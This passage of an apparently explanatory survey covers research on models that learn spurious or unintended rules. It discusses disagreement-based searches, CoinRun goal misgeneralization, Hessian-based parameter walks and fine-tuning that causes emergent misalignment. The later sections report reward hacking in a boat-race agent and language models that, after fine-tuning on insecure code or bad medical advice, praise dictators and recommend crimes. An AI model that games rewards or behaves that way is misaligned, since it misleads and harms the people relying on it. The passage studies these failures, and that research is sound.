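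Labelling random inputs also works but takes more labels. Lee and colleagues show that 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ² random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in accuracy between the best two. On the balanced photographs, the shape head is always right and the background head is right half of the time, so Δ = 0.5, and 36 labels guarantee a 95% chance of success. One label on a photograph of a cow on sand would be enough to identify the shape head. On the digit-and-vehicle images, one label was enough when Lee and colleagues picked the input by disagreement. A person can also choose a head without any new labels by looking at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on.

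For their hardest tests, Lee and colleagues removed every mismatched example from the training data, so the spurious feature predicted the label perfectly. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The middle column gives the better result from two earlier methods that put more weight on examples the model handled badly.

| Task | Ordinary training | Better reweighting method | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
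| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth (spurious: lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractiveness (spurious: smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MNLI (spurious: negation words) | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

The reweighting methods were unlikely to do well here, because they need some mismatched examples in the training data and do not use unlabelled data. Even so, one of them beat DivDis on another CelebA task, wavy hair with high cheekbones, by 83.7% to 67.1%.

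An ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8% on the same version of Waterbirds, and using labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis's gain therefore came from training its heads to differ. Choosing between those heads with 4 labelled target images also worked better than retraining the last layer with 128.

Lee and colleagues also tried the four-tile collages, with four heads. Accuracy was 75.1% on house numbers and 66.1% on clothing, but 53.4% on vehicles, close to chance. When they doubled the width and height of the collages, an earlier method based on input gradients, run with the same settings, found only the digit, while DivDis scored about as well as before. This fits the expectation that comparing outputs is less sensitive to the number of pixels.

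The benefit was smaller for a shortcut that occurs naturally. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain used to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the curve from 0.717 to 0.737. This area measures how well the classifier's scores separate sick patients from healthy ones.

### How much depends on the unlabelled data

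*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested what both methods depend on. It describes an unlabelled set by its spurious ratio *r*, the share of inputs on which the spurious feature indicates the correct class. In the cow and camel example, *r* is 1 for the training photographs, 0.5 for the balanced set and 0 for the mismatched set.

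For linear classifiers on a two-feature task, they prove that D-BAT finds the second rule at r = 0, while a sequential version of DivDis finds it at r = 0.5. If every prediction is certain, D-BAT at r = 0.5 learns the reverse of the first model for any α, because agreeing on even one example makes the penalty infinite. At r = 0, the sequential DivDis learns a diagonal boundary that uses both features equally, and this boundary shifts steadily towards the second feature as r rises to 0.5.

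On the digit-and-vehicle images, each method did best at the predicted ratio and lost up to 30 points away from it. Tuning α separately for each mixture did not remove the pattern. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature:

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled images | D-BAT | DivDis, trained sequentially |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
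| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

On these photographs, having some mismatched images mattered much more than having the ideal share of them.

If the first model relies only on the spurious feature, *r* is its accuracy on the unlabelled data. Labelling 50 random inputs would give an estimate of *r* with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points. Benoit and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to mix the two penalties.

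Lee and colleagues tested a favourable case on Waterbirds. They used the original validation images as unlabelled data, where half the birds of each kind appear on each background, so *r* is 0.5.

### How much depends on the network

Models can disagree without any of them learning the wanted rule. The three models in the lower rows of the DivDis table all fit the training labels, and any two of them agree on at most one of the two mismatched photographs, a cow on sand and a camel in a pasture. Yet none of the three gets more than one photograph right. Benoit and colleagues use a construction from coding theory to prove this more generally. For N unlabelled inputs and two classes, there can be 2N − 1 models that all fit the training data and are no better than guessing on the unlabelled inputs, even though any two of them agree on at most half of those inputs.

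Which of the many disagreeing models training finds therefore depends on the network and its pretraining. Benoit and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, again without mismatched training images:

| Network | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on labelled ImageNet | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
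| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained on labelled ImageNet | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

The 70.5% is lower than Lee and colleagues' 82.4%, probably because Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the data and switched off random image changes during training. On Office-Home, the best network was instead the vision transformer pretrained on labels. Switching to it from the ResNet-50 raised ordinary accuracy by 17.6 points, from 58.3% to 75.9%, while adding D-BAT raised it by only another 3.3 points, to 79.2%.

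Training more models did not make up for a poor choice of network. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, DivDis reached 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

Without pretraining, the second models still learned systematic rules. Benoit and colleagues labelled CIFAR-10 photographs with these rules, then trained pairs of new networks on the labels. The new networks agreed with each other on 81–82% of unseen images, compared with 63% when some of the labels were random. So the rules were easy for networks to learn, but they matched the intended labels only 57–60% of the time.

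Which network works best can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two spurious rules, one that a simple fully connected network prefers and one that a ResNet-18 prefers. When the unlabelled images always contradicted the first rule and were balanced for the second, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When the roles of the rules were reversed, it scored 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with the ResNet.

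### CoinRun: one reward, two goals

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a program, or agent, learns from rewards instead of labels. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and lava, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Two reward functions therefore explain the training record equally well:

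R₁ = 1 on reaching the coin

R₂ = 1 on reaching the right-hand end

They play the parts of *s* and *t*. No amount of play on these levels can separate them.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to "go right" because that is such a simple sequence of actions. They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. These levels distinguish getting the coin from going right, just as a labelled photograph of a cow on sand distinguishes cows from grass. The larger their share, the less often the agents ran past the coin.

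Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, proposed generating both reward functions from the original data, so that "reach the coin" is at least among the candidates. He proposed this because he is concerned about more capable systems. In the podcast interview *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), he describes an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. "Produce videos like these" fits the data perfectly, so the AI might never consider "make real people happy". Armstrong believes the second goal would be fairly easy to find once the first is ruled out, but he has not proved it.

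### Which features count as separate

Armstrong's team started with image classification. One of their simplest tasks, double MNIST, shows what the unlabelled data contribute. Each image has one handwritten digit above another, both zeros in the first class and both ones in the second. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of a zero is also enough to identify the class, as is almost any other piece of either digit, so hundreds of rules fit the training data alone.

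If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one and a one above a zero, the useful division is between rules that use the top digit and rules that use the bottom digit. Rules based on the left and right halves of the top digit give the same answers on these images, so a penalty on agreement cannot distinguish them. If the unlabelled images instead join the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, those two rules give different answers, and the search can separate them. Armstrong concludes that the number of features is partly a human judgement, and that the unlabelled data determine which ones the algorithm should separate.

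Lee and colleagues formalize the same idea by treating two functions as equivalent if both give the same prediction on every unlabelled input. In the cow and camel example, this leaves only the four possibilities in the DivDis table, however many pixels the photographs have.

### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied this approach to the game with an algorithm called ACE:

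1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each.
3. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin.
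4. A person looked at one typical high-reward image for each candidate and chose the coin. This is a single bit of feedback.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coin positions, using the chosen function's estimates as its reward.

The researchers then tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moves to the right | 55.5% |
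| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.7% |

The random agent does well because the coin is often in its path. The standard agent beat it by 3.6 points, a lead that may come only from avoiding monsters and lava, while ACE beat it by 16.2 points. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. Averaging the two rewards is a cautious approach that doesn't require a human to choose between them.

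ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not give its objective, so readers cannot tell how the algorithm separates the two rewards. The test covers one game, with two goals that a person can easily tell apart in a picture. The ACE agent also practised on levels with random coin positions, which the standard agent did not, so some of the 12.6-point difference between them may come from practice. Without a comparison to an agent trained on those levels with the true reward, it is hard to know whether the ACE agent missed the coin in 28% of levels because of a flawed reward estimate or poor play.

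### Whether the unlabelled data already contain the answer

One might object that anyone who collects photographs of cows on sand already knows that the background is a problem and could simply label the photographs. The search would then find only a distinction that the collector had already built into the data.

A balanced unlabelled set can't favour either rule, because it would contain the same four kinds of photograph if the correct labels followed the background instead of the animal. Lee and colleagues describe the unlabelled set as specifying which differences between functions matter most, but choosing the right function still takes a label or a human judgement. The collector also doesn't have to know the competing features. Both methods improved accuracy on Camelyon17 with images from a new hospital, which arrive in the normal course of work.

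The objection is stronger when someone has arranged the mixture. For the chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues sampled equal numbers of unlabelled images with and without a drain, which requires knowing that drains matter. D-BAT's ideal case is more extreme. If every unlabelled photograph is mismatched and there are only two classes, the correct label is always the opposite of the background model's prediction, so anyone who knew this about the set could label all of it without a search.

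Recent work on other uses of unlabelled data also finds that its composition matters. *Position: Unlabeled IS NOT Equal to No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* (2026) notes that internet photographs tend to have an object at the centre because people framed them that way. The paper says that exploiting such regularities is often sensible, but that the results may not carry over to data without them. A large internet collection may therefore give a disagreement search few cows on sand, even if it contains many cows.

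*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies a strong model that learns from a weaker model's guesses about unlabelled data. The strong model's advantage over its teacher shrinks when the share of mismatched examples differs greatly between the labelled and unlabelled data. D-BAT and DivDis need such a difference, because otherwise the unlabelled data would repeat the training correlation. The same photographs of cows on sand could therefore help a search for a second rule but hinder a model that learns by imitating the first.

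## Searching by moving along the curvature of the loss

A search can also work directly in parameter space, using the Hessian to choose which way to move. It doesn't change the loss, as penalties do, or need unlabelled photographs, as disagreement searches do. Ridge Rider starts from a network that has hardly learned anything and follows several paths that lower the loss. Hessian Null Space Continuation starts from a trained network and moves in directions that leave its outputs almost unchanged.

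### Ridge Rider

At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, but the loss curves downward in some directions and upward in others. A Hessian eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is a direction of downward curvature. Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020), in *Ridge Rider*, call such directions ridges and explore them separately:

1. Start at or near a saddle, for example with all weights close to zero.
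2. Compute the eigenvectors of the Hessian and make a copy of the network for each of the most negative eigenvalues. Copies can set off either way along an eigenvector.
3. Move each copy a small step, recompute the eigenvectors, and continue along the one that overlaps most with the previous direction.
4. When the loss stops falling or the direction changes too abruptly, branch again from that point.
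5. Once no direction curves downward, finish with ordinary gradient descent.

The curved cow and camel model shows how this can reach an explanation that training would miss. With the shape feature three times its original size, the loss is

L = (1 − 3u₁² − u₂²)²

At the origin, the loss is 1 and the gradient is zero. The eigenvalue is −12 along u₁ and −4 along u₂. The loss falls in both directions, so the origin is a maximum rather than a saddle point, but the method works the same way. A copy that follows u₁ reaches (0.58, 0), the pure shape model. A copy that follows u₂ reaches (0, 1), the pure background model.

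The stopping rule matters because the curvature along the u₂ axis turns positive at u₂ = 0.58, although the loss keeps falling until u₂ = 1. If the copy stopped at 0.58, the only negative curvature left would be along u₁, so the next branch would add shape to the model.

### Why gradient descent does not branch

Gradient descent doesn't move if it starts at the origin. If it starts nearby, each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. With a learning rate of 0.01, this factor is 1.12 for u₁ and 1.04 for u₂, so after 30 steps the displacement has grown about thirtyfold along u₁ and about threefold along u₂. Starting many copies at slightly different points therefore doesn't help much, because nearly all of them turn towards the direction of most negative curvature. Ridge Rider reaches the background model because it follows its chosen eigenvector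 instead of the gradient.

This works only if the eigenvalues differ. If the features are equal in size, both eigenvalues are −4 and every direction from the origin is an eigenvector, so the eigenvectors don't distinguish the two axes from other directions.

Parker-Holder and colleagues use such repeated eigenvalues. In one of their tests, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. Two strangers who each pick one of the seven best-paying levers at random match once in seven tries on average, so the lever that pays 0.6 is the best choice. The seven equivalent levers give repeated eigenvalues, whose order varies between runs, while the unique lever has its own eigenvalue. The researchers found that independent runs following the unique lever's eigenvector agreed on that lever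 and earned 0.6.

Shape and background features that are equally large are interchangeable in the training loss, but a model that relies on shape can classify a cow on sand differently from one that relies on background. A search that tries only one direction for each distinct eigenvalue could miss one of these explanations.

### What Ridge Rider found

The clearest results come from small decision trees, in which an agent turns left or right at each node and receives 10 or −1 at the end. Parker-Holder and colleagues generated 20 random trees at each of four depths and measured what share of the endings worth 10 each method found. Ridge Rider often found more than 90%. Gradient descent, given the same number of steps, found at most 50%, whether it started at the saddle or at random points.

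A version for larger networks estimates the eigenvectors without computing the full Hessian. The researchers used it to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. When they kept the original direction instead of updating it, accuracy never rose above 90%. The network learned 0 and 1 first when it started on the ridges with the most negative curvature, and 8 first when it started on some of the others. The order of learning differed, but the finished networks may still use the same features.

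The test closest to the cow and camel problem used Colored MNIST. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can score at most 75%. Colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.8% |
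| Ridge Rider | 65.5% | 58.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% | 65.7% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Invariant risk minimisation, an earlier method, looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training set. Ridge Rider clearly stopped relying on colour, but a model that ignored both features would score 50%, so Ridge Rider had learned only part of the shape rule. These figures come from the best point in the search, nine steps along the ridge.

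The Colored MNIST experiment used a modified algorithm that looks for an eigenvector shared by both training sets. This algorithm needs two labelled sets, with the spurious feature more reliable in one than in the other. A single set of images of cows in pastures and camels in deserts would not be enough.

Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems will require handling noise and more efficiently computing eigenvectors from the middle of the spectrum. A useful but slowly learned feature might well lie there.

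### Walking along the flat directions

Someone who already has a good model can start the search there instead. Raghavan and Thomson built connected sets of networks with equivalent performance in *Engineering flexible machine learning systems by traversing functionally-invariant paths* (2022). Huang and colleagues' method, Hessian Null Space Continuation, uses the Hessian to navigate such a set.

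The method begins with a trained network w₀, the anchor, and a set of inputs, the probe set. It measures how far a changed network's outputs have moved from the anchor's:

M(w) = ½ × average over probe inputs of ‖f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)‖²

This function-matching loss and its gradient are both zero at the anchor. The ordinary training loss usually still has a small gradient when training stops, so even a step along a direction with no curvature can raise it. Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on small recurrent networks, using the flat direction in which the training loss rose fastest. Over 300 steps, the training loss grew about tenfold when they tried to preserve it directly, but stayed within 10% of its starting value when they tried to preserve the network's outputs instead.

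In each round of the walk, the flat step moves the weights a short way along directions whose eigenvalues are close to zero. The restoring step then takes a few gradient descent steps on M to undo any change in the outputs. The method recomputes the Hessian from time to time, or whenever M rises too far, because the flat directions change as the weights move.

In the first cow and camel model, with the training photographs as the probe set and the shape model (1, 0) as the anchor, the function-matching loss is

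M = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Its eigenvalue along (1, 1) is 2, half that of the training loss, and (1, −1) is still the flat direction. Ten steps that each subtract 0.1 from w₁ and add 0.1 to w₂ lead from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the background model. The valley is straight, so the restoring step changes nothing.

In the curved model with features of equal size, the flat direction at (1, 0) is (0, 1). A step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), just outside the zero-loss circle, and M rises to 0.00005. The restoring step brings the weights back to about (0.995, 0.0995), where the flat direction has turned by almost 6 degrees. After about 16 such rounds, the weights reach the background model. If the search didn't recompute the Hessian, its steps would point more and more across the valley instead of along it.

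Nothing in M marks (0, 1) as a place to stop. A walk without a target could carry on to (−1, 2), or set off the other way to (2, −1). The method can therefore steer by any differentiable quantity φ, using the direction

d = (I + H/μ)⁻¹ ∇φ

Here H is the Hessian of M, and μ sets how small a curvature must be to count as flat. The formula divides the part of ∇φ along each eigenvector of H by 1 + λ/μ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Suppose φ is the weight on background, whose gradient is (0, 1). With μ = 0.01, the part along (1, 1) shrinks by a factor of 201 and the part along (1, −1) is unchanged, so the direction is about (−0.498, 0.502). The walk increases the weight on background and reduces the weight on shape to compensate.

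For a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, storing the full Hessian would take about 1.9 petabytes. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector doesn't require storing it and takes about as much computation as one gradient, so each step took about a minute on one processor.

### Memory networks without fixed points

Huang and colleagues first tried the method on recurrent networks trained on the same memory task that Qian and Pehlevan used, which has three on-off signals. The trained networks stored each of the signals' eight possible combinations as a fixed point, a pattern of hidden activity that stays the same until new input arrives.

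On a walk with no steering, all eight fixed points disappeared, but the network still did the task. Its activity instead kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that the output layer ignores. An embedding of 131 networks included every saved stage of nine walks, and all 131 had an accuracy above 99.9%.

Steering towards low CKA with the anchor, or towards different dynamics, produced networks that differed from the anchor more than independently trained networks did, even though the steered networks' weights had moved less. Some of these differences affected behaviour outside the training conditions. One steered network recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its hidden activity, and another gradually lost its memories during long periods without input.

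In a 600-step comparison, a network trained with a similarity penalty, as in the earlier searches, exceeded the permitted limit on task loss within 20 steps. It gained nearly all of its difference from the anchor while its loss was high, and only then returned to low loss. The walks stayed below the limit throughout and reached a larger difference at every level of task loss.

The new solutions were also stable. When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the steered networks for 8,000 steps, the weights moved only a little, and the networks kept the properties steering had given them.

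### A vision transformer that looks different inside

Huang and colleagues started from the vision transformer, which was trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They held its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places and steered to lower the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original.

The weights changed by only 1.3% in norm, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the new representation was less similar to the original than the representations of seven independently trained models were, and even less similar than an untrained network's. General damage doesn't explain this, because CKA stayed above 0.98 when the researchers added random noise to the weights until accuracy fell by the same amount.

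The new network still behaved much like the old one. On ordinary photographs, sketches and other unusual renderings of the same classes, it agreed with the original about as well as networks that had repeated the final stage of training with another seed, and generally better. This is what we would expect if the new network had the same explanation with a different internal layout. The experiment shows that CKA constrains behaviour very little, but it does not show that a second way of recognising objects lies close to the first.

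It also affects research that ranks models by their representations. Brain-Score, for example, measures how well a model's hidden activity predicts recordings from monkeys' brains. While holding the outputs nearly fixed, Huang and colleagues could steer one model's score anywhere from 0.618 to 0.719. That range of 0.10 is wider than the range of 0.074 across seven different architectures.

### Agents with another strategy

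In reinforcement learning, the outputs are the agent's actions, so a new strategy has to change them. Huang and colleagues therefore preserved an estimate of the total reward instead of the outputs, and steered towards different actions.

One agent had learned to find the source of a smell in moving air by surging upwind when it detected the smell and sweeping from side to side when it lost the smell. The walk led to an agent that slid to the edge of the plume and followed it smoothly, with no loss of reward. When the wind changed direction partway through, the new agent reached the source more than twice as often as the old one. With a sparse plume or noisy wind, the old agent failed every time and the new one sometimes succeeded. This is much better evidence of a new solution than the vision transformer gives, because the two agents behave differently in conditions that training did not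 cover.

The boat race, a simple grid game, shows that a walk can also lead to a worse solution. The agent is meant to circle a track clockwise. It loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction. Every second tile has an arrow, so an agent circling the track earns 3 points and loses 2 every two moves. It would score the same by repeatedly stepping off one arrow and back on.

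The points are only a proxy for progress around the track, and an agent can earn them with either strategy, just as a classifier can fit the training photographs using either shape or background. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on true progress, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then moved away from each agent's parameters while preserving the proxy reward. Three of the ten walks ended in reward hacking, with the agent stepping on and off one arrow and making no net progress.

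Training on true progress was necessary because agents trained on the proxy find the exploit on their own. The experiment therefore shows how to check a reward for loopholes by starting from an agent that behaves well. It doesn't test the harder case of starting from an agent that already exploits the reward and finding the intended behaviour.

### What the walk can miss

The method preserves outputs only on the probe set, so the choice of probe inputs determines what it can find. If the probe set contains all four combinations of animal and ground in equal numbers, both eigenvalues in the first cow and camel model are 1. No flat direction remains, so the walk cannot leave the shape model. Even if only 5% of the probe photographs are mismatched, the curvature along (1, −1) is 0.1. That is about a nineteenth of the curvature across the valley, which is too steep to count as flat even under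 the loosest cutoff in the main experiments, a thousandth.

A walk can therefore switch the network from using shape to using background only if the two are correlated in the probe set, as they are in the training photographs. With a more varied probe set, the walk keeps the old rule and changes only how the network represents it. Someone who wants a new explanation should choose probe inputs that resemble the training data, then test the resulting network on inputs where shape and background indicate different labels.

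The search also explores only the region around one solution, so it cannot show whether others exist elsewhere. To reach further, Huang and colleagues trained a new network after each walk, penalizing similarity to every network found so far, and started the next walk from it. This produced eight memory networks, and each new one differed more from all its predecessors than two networks trained from different seeds differ from each other. Some stored memories in fixed points, while others had no fixed points.

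### Restarts and evolved activity

Raising the learning rate can also move the network out of a solution, and takes less computation. *Snapshot Ensembles* (2017) lowers the rate until the network settles in a minimum, saves a copy of the network, then sharply raises the rate so that the network leaves that minimum and can settle in another. Several cycles fit into the time of one normal training run. But each cycle uses ordinary gradient descent, and nothing pushes the network towards a different feature. If simplicity bias makes the network learn the background from every new seed, it will probably learn the background again after each restart.

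Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, argue that parameter space is too large to search, so they search for good patterns of hidden activity instead. For each training image, they keep 240 candidate patterns at a time, select the 20 that best predict the correct label, and combine and randomly alter those 20 to make new candidates. They then train a network to reproduce the best patterns. This gave 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training, and 61.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62.3%.

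More independent searches found more varied patterns, and the trained networks' activity differed from that of ordinary networks. Vegesna and Dahal acknowledge that they have not yet shown whether varied patterns lead to varied models. Each pattern only has to give the right label for one training image, so different patterns could express the same rule for new images.

### Random changes to pretrained models

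Gan and Isola (2026) suggest in *Neural Thickets* that large pretrained models may not need a careful search. They added small random noise to every weight of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tested the altered copies on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. In larger models, a larger share of the copies beat the original on a given task. Most were specialists that improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

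These copies differ from the alternatives in the cow and camel model because they do better at a task instead of fitting the same data equally well. Pretraining loss averages over many tasks, so it can be flat around a model while the loss on each task still has lower points nearby.

Some of the improvement is only in how answers are formatted. Gan and Isola kept the 50 best of 3,000 copies of a three-billion-parameter model and combined their answers to school mathematics problems by vote. The vote corrected wrong answers on 12.3% of the problems, but on another 19.0% the original model already had the right number and the vote corrected only the format.

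Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They added a fixed random bias to the model's scores for each possible next word or word piece, kept the biases that worked best on a small validation set, and combined the resulting versions' answers by voting. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for the same number of copies with altered weights. The gains may therefore come from varied answers, selection and voting, so they are weak evidence that models with nearby weights solve problems in different ways.

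Their image experiment bears more directly on spurious features. On Waterbirds, they randomly altered the weights of a large pretrained network, trained a new last layer for each copy and combined the best copies. This raised worst-group accuracy, which here reflects performance on birds whose backgrounds misled the network, by only 0.3 points from 78.9%. Adding random biases to the two class scores raised it by 5.0 points, as did moving the threshold between the classes.

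*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the random search on 18 language models. On school mathematics, on average, a fifth of the altered copies selected for a second test counted as experts. The search found these experts where the region of good solutions was widest.

### What remains of isolated minima

Ridge Rider needs a different route to reach each solution, but the solutions can still be connected. In the cow and camel example, both routes end on the same zero-loss curve, 3u₁² + u₂² = 1. No barrier surrounds the background model; gradient descent misses it because of how it leaves the origin. Ordinary training's failure to reach a solution is therefore poor evidence that the solution is isolated.

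The memory networks are stronger evidence against the picture. Trained curves had already connected networks that use different features, but both networks had to be found first. Huang and colleagues started with one network and found others with different dynamics without crossing high loss. Connectivity-based fine-tuning raises a barrier to move a network away from its old mechanism, but these walks show that a mechanism can also change without a barrier.

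A function-preserving walk can cross a barrier in the full training objective. In the earlier example with a square-root penalty, every training output stays at 0.975 along the walk between the two separate minima, so M stays at zero, but the total loss rises by 0.04 at the halfway point.

None of this shows that all solutions lie in one region. When Huang and colleagues walked away from ten separately trained memory networks, every walk stayed closer in weights to its own starting network than to any of the others. Longer walks might have connected the networks, or there may be gaps between them that no walk can cross.

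Connections may also be harder to follow on more difficult tasks. In image classifiers trained on between 7 and 100 classes, adding classes left a smaller share of directions flat and made the outputs more sensitive to movement along the directions the walk used. Widening the networks had the opposite effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that the effect of adding classes could help explain why landscapes seem to break up into separate basins as tasks get harder.

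## Alternative solutions when fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a small set of examples can change its behaviour narrowly or broadly, and the examples may not determine which. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the case that drew attention to this. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. "Write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit every training example, just as shape and background both distinguish cows from camels in every training photograph.

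Penalizing similarity did not produce clear alternative solutions in Yunis's small language models, but researchers have now trained both a narrow and a broad solution to the same fine-tuning task and compared them.

### Training the narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice in about 60% of its medical answers and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. When the bad advice was diluted 1:12, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

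They succeeded by penalising changes in behaviour outside medicine:

L = L_medical + β KL

L_medical is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on advice in other fields, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The examples from other fields serve the same purpose as the photographs of cows on sand, because the two rules give different answers on them. The training targets for these examples are the original model's predictions.

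A weak penalty could hide the general solution without preventing the model from learning it. With a smaller β, some models seemed narrow but became broadly misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. Models trained with a larger β did not, and the researchers used those for their comparisons.

### Efficiency and stability

A narrow and a general solution were trained in each of three forms. One was a vector added to the activations of layer 24 in a 48-layer model. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, which leave the original weights fixed and add a trainable low-rank matrix.

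To measure efficiency, they scaled each solution's parameters up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss in all three forms, typically with smaller parameters.

To measure stability, they mixed noise into the trained parameters *x*:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

Here *y* is orthogonal to *x*, and ε sets the amount of noise. As ε increased, the narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three forms. A solution that tolerates more noise is likely to fill more of the parameter space, so volume may be one reason training favours the general solution.

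Finally, they removed the KL penalty and continued training the narrow models. Both the vector and the adapters went back to the general solution.

A commenter on the post argued that the general solution's lower loss is unsurprising, since an extra penalty normally worsens the fit to the training data. The return to the general solution is stronger evidence because it happened after the penalty was removed.

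Another commenter asked why a generally misaligned model should be better at giving bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that rare mistakes greatly increase its loss. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. The narrow model gives 0.95 on the 95% of questions it recognises as medical and 0.01 on the 5% it misses. Its average probability is slightly higher (0.903), but its average loss is 0.28, because each missed question has a loss of 4.6. The commenter doubted that a capable model would miss medical questions. One reply was that slight uncertainty would be enough, for instance about whether a pain in the jaw is medical or dental. The post does not test this explanation.

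### Whether the two solutions are separate minima

The narrow models did not stay narrow without the penalty, so they were either minima of the penalised loss only, or minima of the ordinary loss that were too shallow to hold a model during training. The measurements of efficiency and stability show only that training tends toward the general solution, which could be true with or without a loss barrier between the two solutions. A reader asked whether there is a barrier, and a researcher replied that plots of low-loss paths might follow.

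In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for other minima by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate, as snapshot ensembles do. No schedule clearly improved broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They note that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum, or in several that all produce broad misalignment.

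Broad solutions to different tasks appear to share a basin. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports linear mode connectivity between models fine-tuned on different harmful data sets, and the interpolated models were consistently harmful. A shared starting point makes this less surprising, since models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint are considerably better connected than independently trained ones, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Neither source compares a narrow and a broad solution to the same task.

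Nadaf tested whether the broad behaviour spreads easily because it lies along a flat direction of the original model's loss. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the loss rose with the square of the distance along the directions associated with misalignment, as it does at an ordinary minimum. These directions were unusually steep, with about seven times the total curvature of matched random directions.

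### What changes the preference

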